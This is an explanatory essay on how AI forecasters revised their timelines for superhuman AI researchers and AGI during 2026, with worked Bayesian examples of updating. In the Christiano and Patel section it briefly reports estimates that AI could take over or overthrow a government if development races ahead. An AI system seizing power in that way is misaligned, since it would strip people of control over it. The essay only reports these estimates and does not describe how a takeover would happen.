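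The forecast dates changed little in August, but from then on the forecasts explicitly assumed that AI companies would go as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters had not been clear about this before, and some had already been assuming it.

The largest revision followed METR's finding, in November 2026, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher, able to do all AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. The blog thezvi quotes him as saying that all the authors now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

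One report could move the forecast dates by years because it bore directly on the assumption behind the later dates given in December 2025. The forecasters had lowered their expectations of how much AI would speed up research, and METR then estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of a doubling. If METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though overall progress had been running behind it. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

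Lifland's record shows both patterns from the table of probabilities. His dates moved gradually and steadily earlier until April 2025. Then his median for AGI went from 2031 to 2035 in seven months, and a year later he gave AGI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The swing looks like over-reaction, but he gave a reason for each move, and one forecaster's record is far too short to tell.

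### Cotra, Greenblatt, Christiano and Patel

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, revised one of her forecasts within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Of the 19 METR tasks that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

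Besides the new result, her other reason was that a month-long software project usually splits into shorter pieces, much as an arithmetic test of a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore complete much longer projects by dividing them among many copies of itself, and its measured time horizon could rise sharply. She doubted this would work fully, because someone has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

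Cotra kept her forecast at a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her in January that this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right again. So a forecaster can take account of the news and still keep the same number, because a reason to lower it and a reason to raise it can cancel out.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more doubtful, giving about a 6% chance to powerful AI arriving by early 2027 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In 2026 he came to expect faster progress, for reasons he gave in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but that alone hardly changed his view, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He took it more seriously when the next round of models also beat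 his expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided that the results were easy to check.

Bayes' theorem supports revising a forecast after a surprise. Suppose a round of new models beats expectations one time in four if progress is ordinary and three times in four if it has sped up. With these invented numbers, each round that beats expectations triples the odds of a speed-up, so a 10% belief in one becomes 25% after one such round and 50% after two. The second round counts in full only if it is independent of the first, which it isn't if the models in both rounds are built on the same new method.

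thezvi reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's result was well above that.

Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that helped make chatbots useful, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in November 2026, he argued that AI capabilities would probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI automated AI research. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

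Christiano then appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he saw "a reasonable chance" of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. Patel summarised his view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive in that time. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described ten years earlier.

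An OpenAI Foundation board member drew part of his evidence from mathematics, arguing that AI had produced more advances there during October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but also attracts far more investment. His analogy rests on one month in one field. It is weakest where AI research depends on big experiments, because checking a proof takes few resources compared with a large training run.

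Patel and Christiano also discussed why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Their question is a fair challenge to METR's result, but revenue also depends on prices, computing capacity and how quickly customers adopt new tools.

These forecasters' opinions are not independent. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking with Greenblatt. In August 2026 he assumed that AI's benefit to programmers was growing more slowly than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. In November many of the forecasters read the same METR report.

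### Forecasters who moved less

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. The date would have moved somewhat later even without disappointing news, because nearly a year passed without such a system arriving. However, the AI Futures Project shifted its forecasts to earlier dates in the first half of 2026, so the two groups probably weighed the same results differently.

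In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is 23 years after Lifland's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher. The gap overstates their disagreement, because the panel's AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher has to master only one field. The panel also answered about half a year before METR's report. Still, most of the gap probably reflects real disagreement.

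In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had moved their forecast dates later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He expected the "enormous inertia of the real world" to delay any complete change in society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article. METR's November finding doesn't refute this, because it concerns well-specified tasks inside one company.

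Another objection appeared on the blog Second Thoughts. In its own early grading, the AI Futures Project found that events were moving at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but that figure came mainly from benchmarks and data centres. AI's boost to research, which matters most for the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. METR's report is a more direct answer because it estimates the boost itself, so sceptics who relied on this objection now need a reason to doubt METR's estimate.

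A forecaster can expect progress to slow without expecting AGI to come late. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the slower trend, but still said the current rate suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

### Catching up or overreacting

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought the November revisions went in the right direction but came too late. He thought many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months, and he asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show. He had already made large revisions, so he changed his views only a little this time.

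This is a good use of the averaging rule. Anyone who would have guessed the report's conclusion beforehand should have revised their forecast before reading it. But Mowshowitz overstates the point when he writes that a major update "indicates you had previously made a mistake". The forecaster in the worked example went from 10% to 75% without having made a mistake, and forecasters who never have to revise their views that much are probably giving unlikely possibilities too little weight.

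How far a forecaster should move also depends on where they started. If METR would report a doubling 60% of the time when progress really had doubled and 15% of the time when it hadn't (again, invented numbers), someone who thought a doubling was 25% likely should move to 57% after such a report, and someone who thought it was 75% likely should move to 92%. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, but the first person moves almost twice as far.

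There were also reasons not to trust the companies' claims before November. The companies profit when people believe their AI is improving quickly, and staff surveys exaggerate productivity. Forecasters can reasonably give an outside check more weight than another company announcement. However, METR relied on Anthropic's data, and some of the same test scores had already appeared in Anthropic's model documentation. A forecaster who treats Anthropic's estimate and METR's as separate confirmations is partly counting the same scores twice.

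Mowshowitz worried about overreaction too. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and thought some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline instead of one possibility. He pointed out that small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates, and advised against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or only if they don't. Press coverage had changed as much as the forecasts. In January newspapers reported a delay, and by 19 November Croxton (2026) was telling Defense One's readers in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

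Forecasters sometimes revise their views without any new evidence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, and placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. On closer examination, the commenter decided that this wasn't accurate and moved towards slightly later dates, adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". If careful people's dates shift when they think again, a change of a few months after a new model is released may mean very little.

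### Leaving room for surprise

Forecasters can prepare for surprises by giving weight to several trends instead of choosing one. In an invented example, the longest time horizon is 12 hours, and the forecaster considers three doubling times, which imply horizons of about 39, 96 and 192 hours a year later. The horizon turns out to be at least 96 hours.

| Doubling time | Weight beforehand | Chance of at least 96 hours | Weight afterwards |
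| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven months | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Four months | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Three months | 20% | 90% | 45% |

A forecaster who trusted only the seven-month trend gave this result a 5% chance and is shocked by it. A forecaster who used all three trends gave it a 40% chance and can use Bayes' theorem to calculate exactly how to change the weight on each.

To predict when an automated coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project has since August 2026 combined extrapolations of METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would produce than what time horizon it would have.

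The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the benefit from AI doubles at regular intervals. It measures the benefit as uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no benefit. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the benefit doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The benefit then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. If the benefit doubles every 3.5 months, as he calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date is November 2027. If it doubles every five months but uplift was only 1.04 in August 2026, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date is spring 2030.

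All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for each of them, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. If so, all three methods could be wrong in the same way, and combining them would not correct the error.

Forecasters can also widen their ranges. Cotra's 60% range of 15 to 40 hours was narrow for a forecast almost a year ahead. The rule that Farmer and Lafond found for other technologies, applied roughly to AI, would have given a 60% range of about 10 to 57 hours. That range would have better reflected the uncertainty, but its upper end would still have been well below her later guess of over 100 hours.

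Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland likewise moved his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the old model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028 and he chose 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked better. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, so on his newest view both December 2028 and 2030 had been too late for the coder. Unknown errors can make a forecast too slow as well as too fast, so allowing for them should usually widen the range in both directions.

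Finally, a forecaster can say in advance what would change their mind. In spring 2025, Kokotajlo said that if time horizons were already accelerating, it would be clear by the summer and his dates would move earlier. By July METR was reporting a doubling time of about four months since 2024 instead of seven, but in August his median moved later. He may have meant that the doubling time had to keep shrinking, in which case a steady four months would not count. Because he hadn't defined acceleration, nobody else could tell whether his condition had been met.

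In his essay on Anthropic's prediction, Greenblatt credited the company with making one at all, but wished it had defined powerful AI better and made intermediate predictions that people could check along the way. He then described how events up to 2027 would have to unfold for the prediction to be likely.

A useful statement of how a result would change a forecast includes a measure, a date, a threshold, and the forecaster's probability after each outcome. For instance, someone might give a 30% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance that the best public ECI score will reach 178 by March. If a score that high would raise their 30% to 54%, a lower score should reduce it to 14%, because the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal their current 30% (0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 14 = 30). A forecaster who would go up to 54% after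 a high score but stay at 30% after a low one should already be at about 40%.
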